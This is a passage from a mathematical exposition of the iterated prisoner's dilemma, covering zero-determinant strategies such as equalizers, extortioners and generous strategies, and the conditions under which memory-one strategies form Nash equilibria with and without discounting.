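| DC | p_DC q_CD | p_DC | q_CD − 1 | f_DC |
| DD | p_DD q_DD | p_DD | q_DD | f_DD |

Expanding the determinant along the fourth column gives a weighted sum of the four numbers in f, with weights that depend only on the first three columns. If f equals one of those columns, the determinant has two equal columns and is zero. The weights therefore give zero with each of the first three columns, just as v does. When the stationary distribution is unique, only multiples of v have this property, so the weights are the long-run shares times some constant. Dividing by D(p, q, 1), the determinant with four ones in the last column, removes the constant:

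player 1's payoff = D(p, q, (R, S, T, P)) / D(p, q, 1)

player 2's payoff = D(p, q, (R, T, S, P)) / D(p, q, 1).

If both players use the reactive strategy (0.9, 0.3), the weights are −0.2304, −0.0768, −0.0768 and −0.0256, which add up to −0.4096. Dividing each weight by this total gives the shares found earlier, 0.5625, 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0.0625. The determinant with player 1's payoffs in the last column is −1.1008, and dividing it by −0.4096 gives player 1's average payoff, 2.6875, as before.

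The determinant is linear in its last column. Write π for player 1's payoff and π′ for player 2's. For any numbers α, β and γ,

απ + βπ′ + γ = D(p, q, α(R, S, T, P) + β(R, T, S, P) + γ(1, 1, 1, 1)) / D(p, q, 1).

Player 1 can choose p so that the second column equals the fourth. The determinant in the numerator is then zero, hence the name "zero-determinant", and απ + βπ′ + γ = 0 whatever q is. The argument does not depend on the ranking of the payoffs, so it applies to every repeated game with two players and two actions.

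### The shorter argument

The determinant formula covers only matches between two memory-one players, so Press and Dyson need their averaging argument to extend the result to co-players with longer memories. The formula also fails if the stationary distribution is not unique. For example, the numerator and the denominator are both zero for two tit-for-tat players.

Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoids both with a proof that he credits to Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. It concerns player 1's column, which we can write as

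p̃ = (p_CC − 1, p_CD − 1, p_DC, p_DD).

Let y(t) be the probability that player 1 cooperates in round t. This is v_CC(t) + v_CD(t), because player 1 cooperates in exactly those two outcomes. The probability that player 1 cooperates in the next round is

y(t + 1) = p_CC v_CC(t) + p_CD v_CD(t) + p_DC v_DC(t) + p_DD v_DD(t).

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives

y(t + 1) − y(t) = (p_CC − 1)v_CC(t) + (p_CD − 1)v_CD(t) + p_DC v_DC(t) + p_DD v_DD(t).

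Now add this up over the first n rounds. On the left, everything cancels except y(n + 1) − y(1), which lies between −1 and 1. Dividing by n and letting n grow makes it vanish. The long-run shares of the outcomes therefore satisfy

(p_CC − 1)v_CC + (p_CD − 1)v_CD + p_DC v_DC + p_DD v_DD = 0.

The equation means that, in the long run, player 1 switches from cooperation to defection as often as from defection to cooperation. The proof makes no assumptions about player 2's strategy, which may have any amount of memory. If the running averages do not converge, the equation still holds for every limit point of those averages.

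The earlier match between (0.9, 0.3) and a co-player who repeats the cycle C, C, D illustrates this. With the reactive player's move listed first, 40% of rounds end in CC, 30% in CD, 26.7% in DC and 3.3% in DD. This player stops cooperating in 0.1 × 40% + 0.7 × 30% = 25% of rounds and resumes in 0.9 × 26.7% + 0.3 × 3.3% = 25%.

If p̃ = α(R, S, T, P) + β(R, T, S, P) + γ(1, 1, 1, 1), then averaging both sides over the long-run shares gives the forced relation 0 = απ + βπ′ + γ.

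### Which relations a player can force

Written out, the requirement on p̃ is four equations:

p_CC − 1 = (α + β)R + γ

p_CD − 1 = αS + βT + γ

p_DC = αT + βS + γ

p_DD = (α + β)P + γ.

Three numbers determine four probabilities, so most memory-one strategies do not qualify. For the usual payoffs, *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* eliminates α, β and γ and obtains the test

3p_CC − 2p_CD − 2p_DC + p_DD = 1.

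Tit-for-tat passes. Win-stay lose-shift gives 4, grim 3, and always cooperate and always defect 0. For a reactive strategy the left side reduces to p_C − p_D, which is 1 only for tit-for-tat. In the donation game the same elimination gives p_CC + p_DD = p_CD + p_DC, which every reactive strategy satisfies. (The strategy (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats the player's first move forever, passes both tests but forces nothing, because its p̃ is zero.)

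The probabilities also have to lie between 0 and 1, so the first two entries of p̃ can't be positive and the last two can't be negative. If the entries have these signs, the player can multiply p̃ by a small enough positive number to bring the probabilities into range without changing the relation. A smaller multiple makes the player change moves less often.

The signs rule out some relations. For example, a player cannot fix their own payoff, which would require β = 0. The first and last equations would then give αR + γ ≤ 0 ≤ αP + γ, so α could not be positive, because R > P. The other two would give αS + γ ≤ 0 ≤ αT + γ, so α could not be negative, because T > S. The only solution is α = γ = 0, which places no constraint on the payoffs. A player can, however, fix the co-player's payoff.

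### Equalizers

An equalizer holds the co-player's payoff at some value κ. Setting α = 0 and eliminating β and γ gives Press and Dyson's formulas:

p_CD = [p_CC (T − P) − (1 + p_DD)(T − R)] / (R − P)

p_DC = [(1 − p_CC)(P − S) + p_DD (R − S)] / (R − P)

κ = [(1 − p_CC)P + p_DD R] / [(1 − p_CC) + p_DD].

With p_CC = 0.9 and p_DD = 0.1, the first formula gives p_CD = (3.6 − 2.2)/2 = 0.7 and the second gives p_DC = (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2. The resulting strategy, (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1), fixes the co-player's payoff at (0.1 + 0.3)/0.2 = 2.

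We can see how it works by comparing p̃ with what the co-player has just earned.

| Last outcome | Co-player's payoff | Excess over 2 | Entry of p̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3 | 1 | −0.1 |
| CD | 5 | 3 | −0.3 |
| DC | 0 | −2 | 0.2 |
| DD | 1 | −1 | 0.1 |

Each entry of p̃ is −0.1 times the excess, the co-player's payoff minus 2. The more the co-player has just earned above 2, the more likely the player is to switch from cooperation to defection. If the co-player has earned less than 2, the player may switch from defection to cooperation. Over long-run play, the entries of p̃ average to zero, so the excesses do too. Tripling p̃ gives the strategy (0.7, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3), which also holds the co-player's average payoff at 2 but reacts more quickly.

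Against a co-player who always cooperates, the equalizer cooperates two thirds of the time, so the co-player earns 3 × 2/3 = 2. Against one who always defects, it cooperates a quarter of the time, and the co-player earns 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 2. The equalizer's own payoff is 3.67 in the first match and 0.75 in the second, so a player who fixes the co-player's payoff still has a payoff that depends on the co-player's strategy.

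The value κ can be anything from P to R. Shulman (2012) points out in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that it cannot be lower because the co-player can secure P by always defecting, and cannot be higher because a co-player who always cooperates never gets more than R.

When two players use the same equalizer, every slope is zero and each player earns κ whatever they do, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Two different equalizers also form a Nash equilibrium, for the same reason. Games that are not additive have no reactive equalizers, but they still have a two-dimensional family of memory-one equalizers.

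Press saw this as the basis for a treaty in which both players agree to hold each other's payoff at R, for instance with (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3). Neither can raise their own payoff by cheating, and either can respond to cheating by setting the other's payoff lower for a while. Holding each other's payoff at R is an equilibrium, but a weak one, because a player who switches to always defecting against (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3) still earns 3 and cuts the other player's payoff to 0.5. Only the threat of a lower payoff gives either player a reason to keep the agreement, and a player who carries out that threat by changing strategy is no longer using a memory-one strategy.

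Equalizers were known before 2012. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, trace them to a 1997 paper by Maarten Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, who derived them without determinants. Sigmund and Nowak said on the website Edge that they had known how to fix an opponent's payoff but had not known about the much larger class of strategies that force a linear relation between the two players' payoffs.

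### Extortion

An extortioner claims a fixed multiple of whatever the co-player earns above P:

π − P = χ(π′ − P), with χ > 1.

The number χ is the *extortion factor*. With the usual payoffs, the strategies that force this relation are

(1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0),

where φ is the multiple discussed above and can be at most 1/(4χ + 1). For χ = 3 the upper limit is 1/13. Press and Dyson take half of that and get (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0).

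If the co-player always cooperates, the extortioner using this strategy cooperates in 7/11 of rounds. The co-player earns 21/11, or about 1.91, and the extortioner earns 41/11, or about 3.73. Their surpluses over P are 10/11 and 30/11, a ratio of 1 to 3. Anything that raises the co-player's payoff raises the extortioner's by three times as much. Full cooperation gives both players their highest payoffs on the line, so the co-player can't do better.

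Even a co-player who has always defected has a reason to start cooperating. Suppose the co-player cooperates once after mutual defection and otherwise defects. It earns 0 instead of 1 in that round. The extortioner then cooperates with probability 7/26, and each time it cooperates while the co-player defects, it cooperates again with probability 1/2. This gives an average of 7/13 rounds in which the co-player earns 5 instead of 1. The net gain is 28/13 − 1 = 15/13, which matches Press and Dyson's general formula for the slope of the co-player's score as it begins to cooperate after mutual defection. The formula also shows that the slope would be negative if T + S were less than 2P, so an extortioner could not then count on a gradual learner to start cooperating.

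If the co-player cooperates fully, an extortioner with factor χ earns (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and the co-player earns (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). As χ grows, the extortioner's payoff rises toward 13/3 and the co-player's falls toward 1, so in the limit the co-player gains nothing by cooperating.

An extortioner never earns less than the co-player in the long run. When T + S exceeds 2P, as it does here, the two payoffs add up to at least 2P, so neither player's surplus over P can be negative, and the extortioner's is at least as large as the co-player's. But mutual extortion is not an equilibrium. If both players use factor 3, each surplus must be three times the other, so both are zero and each player earns P = 1. Either could earn 1.91 by switching to always cooperate.

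### Generous strategies

Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, who wrote the commentary that accompanied Press and Dyson's paper, replaced P with R in the relation:

R − π = χ(R − π′), with χ > 1.

If the players fall short of full cooperation, the generous player bears χ times as much of the loss as the co-player. For the usual payoffs, Shulman gives a family of strategies that force this relation:

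p_CC = 1, p_CD = (χ − 1)/(3χ + 2), p_DC = 1, p_DD = 2(χ − 1)/(3χ + 2).

With χ = 2 the formula gives (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4). The player cooperates with probability 1/8 after only the opponent defected, and with probability 1/4 after both defected. At χ = 1 the formula gives tit-for-tat. As χ grows, the strategy approaches (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3), the equalizer in the treaty example.

If the co-player always defects against the generous strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), the generous player cooperates in 2/9 of all rounds. The co-player then averages 1.89 per round and the generous player 0.78, compared with 3 each if both cooperated. Defecting therefore lowers the co-player's own payoff by 1.11, although it lowers the generous player's by 2.22.

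Two players who use the same generous strategy earn R each. A deviator can earn more than R only if the generous player does too, and the payoffs would then add up to more than 2R. This is impossible if 2R > T + S, so every generous strategy with χ > 1 is a Nash equilibrium under that condition. If 2R were smaller than T + S, a deviator could sometimes raise both payoffs above R by taking turns with the other player to defect. For tit-for-tat, where χ = 1, the players must also open with cooperation.

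This equilibrium gives a stronger incentive to cooperate than the treaty. A deviator who earns exactly R against a generous strategy also leaves the other player with R, so both cooperate in all but a negligible share of rounds. Against the equalizer (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3), a deviator can earn R and still exploit the other player.

### Forcing a relation and being a best response

This table gives the long-run payoffs from matches with the three example strategies. Each cell gives the payoff of the player using the strategy in the column heading, followed by the co-player's payoff.

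| Co-player | Equalizer (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Extortioner (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) | Generous (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.67, 2 | 3.73, 1.91 | 3, 3 |
| Always defect | 0.75, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.78, 1.89 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Same strategy | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

All three players control the relation between the payoffs equally well. Whether they are in equilibrium depends on which relation they choose. Except for the relation π = π′ that tit-for-tat forces, we can write the relations that a player can still force with discounting as

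π′ − κ = m(π − κ), with m between −1 and 1.

Two players who use the same strategy of this kind earn κ each. Equalizers have m = 0 and are always equilibria. If m is positive and the co-player switches to always cooperating, the player earns at least R, so the co-player earns more than κ unless κ = R. The strategy is therefore an equilibrium only if it is generous. If m is negative and the co-player switches to always defecting, the player earns at most P, so the co-player earns more than κ unless κ = P.

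The last case gives another kind of equilibrium. An example is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), for which κ = 1 and m = −1/9. Like the extortioner, a player with this strategy never resumes cooperation after mutual defection, and two such players earn 1 each. But a co-player who always cooperates earns only 0.6, while the player earns 4.6. No deviator can earn more than 1, because the player would then earn so much less than 1 that the payoffs would add up to less than 2, and they always add up to at least 2. Akin proves more generally that in games with T + S > 2P, a co-player who sometimes cooperates after mutual defection earns less than P.

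An extortioner takes most of the gains when the other player always cooperates, but this pair of strategies is not a Nash equilibrium. Always cooperating is a best response to extortion, but extortion is not a best response to always cooperating, since always defecting would earn 5 instead of 3.73. The folk theorem does allow the payoffs 3.73 and 1.91 in equilibrium, with other strategies. Hilbe and colleagues report that some economists saw little new in zero-determinant strategies for this reason. They reply that the folk theorem assumes a co-player who wants to maximise their own payoff, whereas the linear relation between the two players' payoffs holds whatever the co-player wants.

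Winning individual matches also doesn't guarantee a high total score against many co-players. Shulman discusses a computer tournament in which Stewart and Plotkin entered about twenty strategies. Always defect won the most matches but scored the fewest points in total. An extortioner with factor 2 came second in matches won and second to last in points. A generous strategy with factor 2 scored slightly more than generous tit-for-tat. In an evolving population, extortioners also have the problem of meeting each other.

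### Extortion as an ultimatum

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. Press and Dyson argue that extortion turns the prisoner's dilemma into an ultimatum game if the co-player has a "theory of mind", meaning that the co-player believes the extortioner might change strategy in response. Such a co-player can reject the division by defecting. With factor 3, this lowers the co-player's payoff by 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by 2.73, and the extortioner may then offer a lower factor. If the extortioner has fixed the strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch", rejecting the offer achieves nothing.

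This argument depends on who can commit to a strategy, which the definition of the repeated game does not specify. If the extortioner would lower the factor after enough refusals, that plan is part of the strategy, which therefore has a long memory. Shulman makes the same point about a co-player who refuses in the hope of better terms. So in the game as defined, two players who bargain over extortion factors are not using memory-one strategies, and the linear relation need not hold over the whole match.

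Akin proposes a milder refusal, which is to answer extortion with a generous strategy. The payoffs follow from the two relations that the players force. If the extortioner uses factor 3 and the co-player uses (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), then

π − 1 = 3(π′ − 1) and 3 − π′ = 2(3 − π),

so the extortioner earns 2.2 and the co-player 1.4. The refusal costs the co-player 0.51 per round compared with giving in, instead of 0.91. And the extortioner can now raise their own payoff from 2.2 to 3 by switching to full cooperation, whereas against a co-player who always defects there would be nothing to gain.

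Human players also seem reluctant to accept extortion. Hilbe and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played against computer programs. The extortionate programs earned more than their human co-players in every game, but the generous programs earned more on average than the extortionate ones. Full cooperation was the best response in every treatment, yet people became more cooperative over time only when the program was generous.

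### Discounting and longer memory

With a discount factor δ below 1, the opening move enters the equation. Hilbe and colleagues show that the discounted shares of the four outcomes satisfy

v_CC + v_CD = (1 − δ)p₀ + δ(p_CC v_CC + p_CD v_CD + p_DC v_DC + p_DD v_DD).

The left side is the player's discounted share of cooperation. The first term on the right comes from the opening move and the second from all later responses. As δ approaches 1, the equation becomes the undiscounted one.

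The opening move can decide whether a strategy is extortionate or generous. Hilbe and colleagues use (1, 1/8, 3/4, 0) at δ = 0.8 as an example of both. A player who uses these probabilities and defects first enforces π − 1 = 2(π′ − 1), and two such players defect forever but are not in equilibrium. If the player cooperates first, the enforced relation is 3 − π = 2(3 − π′), and two such players cooperate forever in equilibrium.

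These results left open whether a player with a longer memory could force relations that a memory-one player cannot. In November 2025, Dimou and McAvoy answered a general version of this question in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*. They consider games with any finite number of actions and any quantity that depends on the two moves in a round, and ask when a player can make the quantity's expected discounted average zero whatever the co-player does. A sufficiently patient player can do this exactly when it has one action, possibly randomised, that never makes the quantity negative, and another that never makes it positive. The player can then correct any past surplus or shortfall by shifting between the two.

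For an equalizer at 2, the quantity is the co-player's payoff minus 2. It is positive (1 or 3) when the player cooperates and negative (−2 or −1) when the player defects, so the player can force it to average zero. Dimou and McAvoy give a formula for the lowest discount factor that allows this, which is 1/2 in this example. Below that, the game is too short on average for the corrections to take effect, however much the player remembers. At exactly 1/2, a memory-one player can still force the average to zero by tossing a coin to choose the first move and then using (1, 0, 1/2, 0).

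Their main theorem is that if any strategy can force a relation, some *reactive learning strategy* can too. Such a strategy needs only one round of memory, in a slightly extended sense, because it depends on the co-player's last move and on the probability with which the player chose their own last action, rather than on the action itself. If the quantity is additive in the two players' moves, an ordinary reactive strategy is enough, which explains why reactive players have so much control in the donation game.

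The same condition shows why tit-for-tat can equalise payoffs only without discounting. The difference π − π′ is 0 or −5 if the player cooperates and 5 or 0 if the player defects. Because the two ranges meet at zero, there is no margin for discounted later rounds to make up fully for earlier differences. For example, a co-player who always defects against tit-for-tat stays ahead by 5(1 − δ).

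## The classes of memory-one Nash equilibria

Two players who use the same memory-one strategy can be in equilibrium while they cooperate in every round, defect in every round, or take turns exploiting each other. Whether they are in equilibrium depends mostly on how the strategy responds to outcomes that don't occur when both players follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two inequalities determine this for each pattern. Equalizers are another class. Numerical examples use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 unless stated otherwise.

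### Mutual cooperation

If p_CC = 1 and both players open with cooperation, each earns R. Akin works out when no deviator can earn more in the long run. The derivation starts from the fact that a memory-one player stops cooperating as often as they resume it. With p_CC = 1, the player can stop only after CD and resume only after DC or DD, so

(1 − p_CD) v_CD = p_DC v_DC + p_DD v_DD.

The player's move comes first here, so the deviator gets T in CD, S in DC and P in DD. Compared with steady cooperation, the deviator's gain per round is

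(T − R) v_CD − (R − S) v_DC − (R − P) v_DD.

Multiplying by 1 − p_CD and substituting the first equation gives

(1 − p_CD) × gain = [p_DC(T − R) − (1 − p_CD)(R − S)] v_DC + [p_DD(T − R) − (1 − p_CD)(R − P)] v_DD.

No deviator gains if neither bracket is positive, which means

p_DD(T − R) ≤ (1 − p_CD)(R − P)

p_DC(T − R) ≤ (1 − p_CD)(R − S).

The inequality for p_DD ensures that a co-player cannot gain by always defecting. Such a co-player never produces DC, so only the bracket with p_DD counts, and the co-player gains if it is positive. The inequality for p_DC likewise rules out a gain from the strategy (0, 1, 1, 1), which defects only after mutual cooperation and never produces DD. Both inequalities are therefore necessary as well as sufficient. The one exception is (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats its own last move. It satisfies both inequalities because every term is zero, but a co-player who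 defects against it gets T forever.

Each inequality compares a gain with the loss that follows it. A player who always defects gets T for an average of 1/(1 − p_CD) rounds before the co-player stops cooperating, then P for an average of 1/p_DD rounds before the co-player resumes. The player gains nothing by always defecting if the total gain, at T − R per round while the co-player cooperates, is no more than the total loss, at R − P per round while the co-player defects. A player using (0, 1, 1, 1) defects the same number of times on average before the co-player stops cooperating, but then cooperates while the co-player defects for an average of 1/p_DC rounds, losing R − S in each.

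With the usual payoffs, the conditions are p_DD ≤ 1 − p_CD and p_DC ≤ 1.5(1 − p_CD).

| Strategy | p_DD and its limit | p_DC and its limit | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 1.5 | yes |
| Tit-for-tat (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 1 | 1, 1.5 | yes |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1, 1 | yes, on the boundary |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0.75 | no |
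| Win-stay lose-shift (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.5 | yes, on the boundary |
| (1, 0.5, 0, 0.4) | 0.4, 0.5 | 0, 0.75 | yes |
| (1, 0.5, 0, 0.6) | 0.6, 0.5 | 0, 0.75 | no |
| Always cooperate (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | no |

The conditions are not very demanding. If p_CC = 1 and the other three probabilities are drawn at random from the unit cube, both conditions hold with probability 23/54, or about 43%. When both hold with equality, as they do for (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3), a deviator's gain is zero under any strategy, and the original strategy is an equalizer.

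Slowing a strategy down doesn't affect whether it meets these conditions. If a player is only a tenth as likely to change moves after each outcome, the profitable and the costly runs both become ten times as long. Tit-for-tat then becomes (1, 0.9, 0.1, 0), which is still an equilibrium, even though a cooperating player keeps cooperating after nine defections in ten. This holds only because payoffs are long-run averages, which delay doesn't affect.

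### When the co-player has a reason to cooperate

When cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by deviating, but a deviation may earn just as much. Against win-stay lose-shift, a player who always defects earns 5 and 1 in turn, which averages 3, the same as cooperation. The win-stay lose-shift player averages only 0.5. Generous tit-for-tat has a similar weakness at g = 1/3. The deviator (0, 1, 1, 1) still earns 3 against it, while the generous player's payoff falls to 2.375.

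Akin calls a strategy *good* if p_CC = 1 and a co-player can earn R or more only when both players earn exactly R. The equation for the gain shows that a strategy with p_CC = 1, other than the repeating strategy, is good exactly when both inequalities are strict. Both brackets are then negative, so a deviator can earn R only if DC and DD occur in a negligible share of rounds. The player then almost never stops cooperating, so CD must also be negligible. Grim, tit-for-tat, and generous tit-for-tat with g below 1/3 are good. Akin calls strategies that satisfy only the weak inequalities "of Nash type".

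Hilbe and colleagues (2015) extend the idea to discounted payoffs and call the strategies *partners*. A partner never defects first, and any co-player who pushes the partner's payoff below R also ends up below R. They call the weaker version, which is equivalent to equilibrium, a "mild partner". Glynatsi and colleagues (2024) use "partner" for this weaker property, as did the discussion of reactive strategies. So win-stay lose-shift at T = 5 is a partner in the 2024 sense but not in the 2015 sense.

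Even a good strategy doesn't guarantee that the player earns R, because a co-player who doesn't mind losing can still lower the player's payoff. The player's payoff can also rise above R. Akin points out that when (0, 1, 1, 1) is played against grim, the grim player ends up defecting against a steady cooperator and earns 5, while the cooperator earns 0.

### Partners and rivals

Some players care more about staying ahead than about earning a lot. Hilbe and colleagues call a strategy *competitive* if the player's payoff is never below the co-player's. Later papers call such strategies *rivals*. Wang and Lin (2020), in *Nice Invincible Strategy for the Average-Payoff IPD*, show that without discounting the conditions are

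p_DD = 0, p_CD + p_DC ≤ 1 and p_CD < 1.

If p_DD were positive, a player who always defects would do better. With p_DD = 0, the player resumes cooperation only after DC, so p_DC v_DC is at least (1 − p_CD) v_CD. Since p_DC is at most 1 − p_CD, DC is at least as frequent as CD, which means the player exploits the co-player at least as often as the co-player exploits the player.

These conditions don't depend on the payoffs, and they are neither necessary nor sufficient for a strategy to be a Nash equilibrium. Always defect is competitive and an equilibrium. The extortioner (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) is competitive but not an equilibrium, while generous tit-for-tat can be an equilibrium even though it is not competitive.

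Without discounting, a strategy can be both a partner and a rival, because a rival's p_CC is unrestricted. Wang and Lin prove that every competitive strategy with p_CC = 1 is good, because the co-player can't earn more than the player and the two payoffs can't add up to more than 2R. Tit-for-tat and grim both qualify. With discounting, no strategy can be both, because a competitive player must open with defection. Otherwise, a co-player who always defects gains a lead in the first round that the player never fully recovers. Hilbe and colleagues find that the condition on the other two probabilities becomes δ(p_CD + p_DC) ≤ 1.

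Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, observe that partners do well in large populations and rivals in head-to-head matches. By exhaustive enumeration, they found strategies that are both, including one they named CAPRI after its rules: cooperate, accept, punish, recover, and defect otherwise. But Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, write that no memory-one strategy is both. This seems to contradict the case of tit-for-tat, but the two are consistent if a strategy's cooperation with itself has to survive occasional mistakes, because two tit-for-tat players who make rare mistakes cooperate only half the time.

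### The five deterministic patterns with discounting

In their leader–follower paper, LaPorte and colleagues give the discounted conditions for every class in which both players have the same four response probabilities, neither randomises while both keep to the strategy, and play is periodic from the first round. There are five such patterns. The conditions are easiest to read with

ρ = (1 − δ)/δ,

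which is the discount rate in the economist's sense, because δ = 1/(1 + ρ). It is 1/9 at δ = 0.9 and falls to zero as players become patient.

| Play | Openings and fixed responses | Equilibrium conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CC in every round | both open C; p_CC = 1 | (p_DD + ρ)(T − R) ≤ (1 − p_CD)(R − P) and (p_DC + ρ)(T − R) ≤ (1 − p_CD)(R − S) |
| DD in every round | both open D; p_DD = 0 | p_DC(R − P) ≤ (1 − p_CC + ρ)(P − S) and p_DC(T − P) ≤ (1 − p_CD + ρ)(P − S) |
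| CD and DC in turn | one opens C, the other D; p_CD = 0, p_DC = 1 | p_CC(T − S) ≤ (2 + ρ)(T − R) and (1 − p_DD)(T − S) ≥ (2 + ρ)(P − S) |
| CC and DD in turn | both open C or both D; p_CC = 0, p_DD = 1 | p_CD(R − P) ≤ (2 + ρ)(R − T) and (1 − p_DC)(R − P) ≥ (2 + ρ)(S − P) |
| CD in every round | one opens C, the other D; p_CD = 1, p_DC = 0 | (1 − p_CC)(S − T) ≤ ρ(T − R), p_DD(T − S) ≤ ρ(S − P), (1 − p_CC)(T − P) + p_DD(T − R) ≥ ρ(R − T) and p_CC(P − S) + p_DD(S − R) ≥ (1 + ρ)(P − S) |

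LaPorte and colleagues derive these with the four-follower test. For mutual cooperation there is also a direct route. If the player opens with cooperation and p_CC = 1, the discounted shares of the outcomes satisfy

(1 − p_CD) v_CD = (p_DC + ρ) v_DC + (p_DD + ρ) v_DD.

This is Akin's equation with ρ added to both probabilities of resuming cooperation, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. The possibility that the game ends during a punishment weakens deterrence in the same way as the possibility that the player forgives.

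### How patient cooperators must be

For grim, the conditions reduce to 2ρ ≤ 2 and 2ρ ≤ 3. The first is tighter and gives ρ ≤ 1, so grim is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2.

Tit-for-tat has p_DC = 1, so it must also satisfy 2(1 + ρ) ≤ 3. Since 1 + ρ = 1/δ, this requires δ ≥ 2/3. Below that threshold, a player facing tit-for-tat earns more by alternating between defection and cooperation than by always cooperating.

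Win-stay lose-shift has p_DD = 1 and must satisfy 2(1 + ρ) ≤ 2, which is impossible for any δ below 1. Without discounting, a single defection against it breaks even, so any discounting makes defecting profitable. In general the strategy needs δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P), along with a weaker condition, so at T = 4.5 it is an equilibrium when δ ≥ 3/4. In the donation game the threshold is c/(b − c), which is below 1 only if the benefit b is more than twice the cost c.

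Discounting also limits how forgiving a strategy can be and how slowly it can react in equilibrium. Generous tit-for-tat can forgive a defection with probability at most 1 − 2/(3δ), which is about 0.26 at δ = 0.9, compared with 1/3 without discounting. The slow version of tit-for-tat, (1, 0.9, 0.1, 0), requires δ ≥ 20/21, or about 0.95.

Lowering any of p_CD, p_DC and p_DD makes the cooperative conditions easier to meet, and grim sets all three to zero. Hilbe and colleagues conclude that if any memory-one partner exists for a given game and δ, grim is one. No memory-one strategy can therefore sustain mutual cooperation below grim's threshold, which is

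δ = (T − R)/(T − P).

### Mutual defection

Always defect satisfies the conditions for mutual defection at every δ, because p_DC = 0 makes both left sides zero. Against other strategies with p_DD = 0, the co-player may gain by restoring cooperation. A deviator who always cooperates earns S for 1/p_DC rounds on average before the player cooperates, and then earns R until the player defects again. The inequality containing R − P ensures that this deviator gains nothing overall. The inequality containing T − P ensures the same for the strategy (0, 0, 0, 1), which cooperates once after mutual defection and then defects to exploit any cooperation it receives in return.

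Without discounting, the usual payoffs give the conditions 2p_DC ≤ 1 − p_CC and 4p_DC ≤ 1 − p_CD for a defecting equilibrium. An extortioner with factor 3 fails the first, because 2 × 7/26 is about 0.54 and 1 − p_CC is 2/13, or about 0.15. About 10% (5/48) of the strategies with p_DD = 0 satisfy both conditions. At these payoffs and without discounting, cooperative equilibria are therefore about four times as common within their cube as defecting ones are within theirs. More discounting shifts the comparison toward defection, because ρ tightens the conditions for cooperation and loosens those for defection.

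The opening move can determine which pattern an equilibrium produces. Two players with grim's response probabilities cooperate forever if both start by cooperating and defect forever if both start by defecting. Both pairs are equilibria when δ is at least 1/2.

### Taking turns

When players alternate between CD and DC, each averages (T + S)/2 in the long run. A deviator can break the pattern by cooperating on a turn to defect, which produces CC, or by defecting on a turn to cooperate, which produces DD. Without discounting, the deviator's gain over alternation is

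[p_CC(T − S)/2 − (T − R)] v_CC + [(P − S) − (1 − p_DD)(T − S)/2] v_DD.

Requiring both brackets to be at most zero gives the conditions in the table with ρ = 0. For the usual payoffs, these conditions are p_CC ≤ 4/5 and p_DD ≤ 3/5. If the alternators cooperated with a higher probability after either kind of break, the co-player would gain by causing that break.

Alternation yields less than steady cooperation, but it can be an equilibrium outcome when players are less patient. It requires δ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P), which is 1/4 here, compared with 1/2 for mutual cooperation. At δ = 0.3, for example, two players with the responses (0, 0, 1, 0) who open with different moves are in equilibrium. The player who cooperates first has a discounted payoff of 1.15, slightly more than the 1 they would get by always defecting.

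Tit-for-tat also belongs to this class if the players open with different moves. It satisfies the conditions when δ is between 1/4 and 2/3. Above 2/3, a player whose turn it is to defect gains by cooperating instead, which turns the alternation into mutual cooperation.

In a prisoner's dilemma with T + S < 2P, alternation is worse for both players than mutual defection, and it is not an equilibrium however patient the players are.

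### Two patterns the prisoner's dilemma rules out

In equilibrium, players can't repeat the same CD outcome in every round of a prisoner's dilemma, because the cooperator would earn S forever and could get at least P by always defecting. In a Snowdrift game, S exceeds P, so the cooperator may be willing to keep cooperating. But if the players are patient, the defector's p_DD must be small. Otherwise the cooperator could gain by defecting until the defector cooperated, after which the roles would stay reversed. With T = 5, R = 3, S = 2, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, p_DD can be at most 1/27.

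The alternation between CC and DD fails for a different reason. A player who defects in a round of mutual cooperation gains T − R at once, and the co-player has no harsher response available than defection, which was due in the next round anyway. After that round of mutual defection, both return to cooperation on schedule. The condition p_CD(R − P) ≤ (2 + ρ)(R − T) expresses this: its right side is negative whenever T > R. (LaPorte and colleagues' commentary gives the excluding condition as T > P, but their inequality implies T > R. The stag hunt below shows that T > P is not enough to exclude the pattern.)

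A *stag hunt* has R > T > P > S, so the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate and the best reply to defection is to defect. Two players who both use (0, 0, 1, 1) switch moves every round regardless of what the other does. If they start with the same move, each always makes the best reply, and neither can influence the other's moves, so they are in equilibrium. With R = 5, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, they each average 3 per round, although steady cooperation would give them 5.

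### The list of 2014 and its correction

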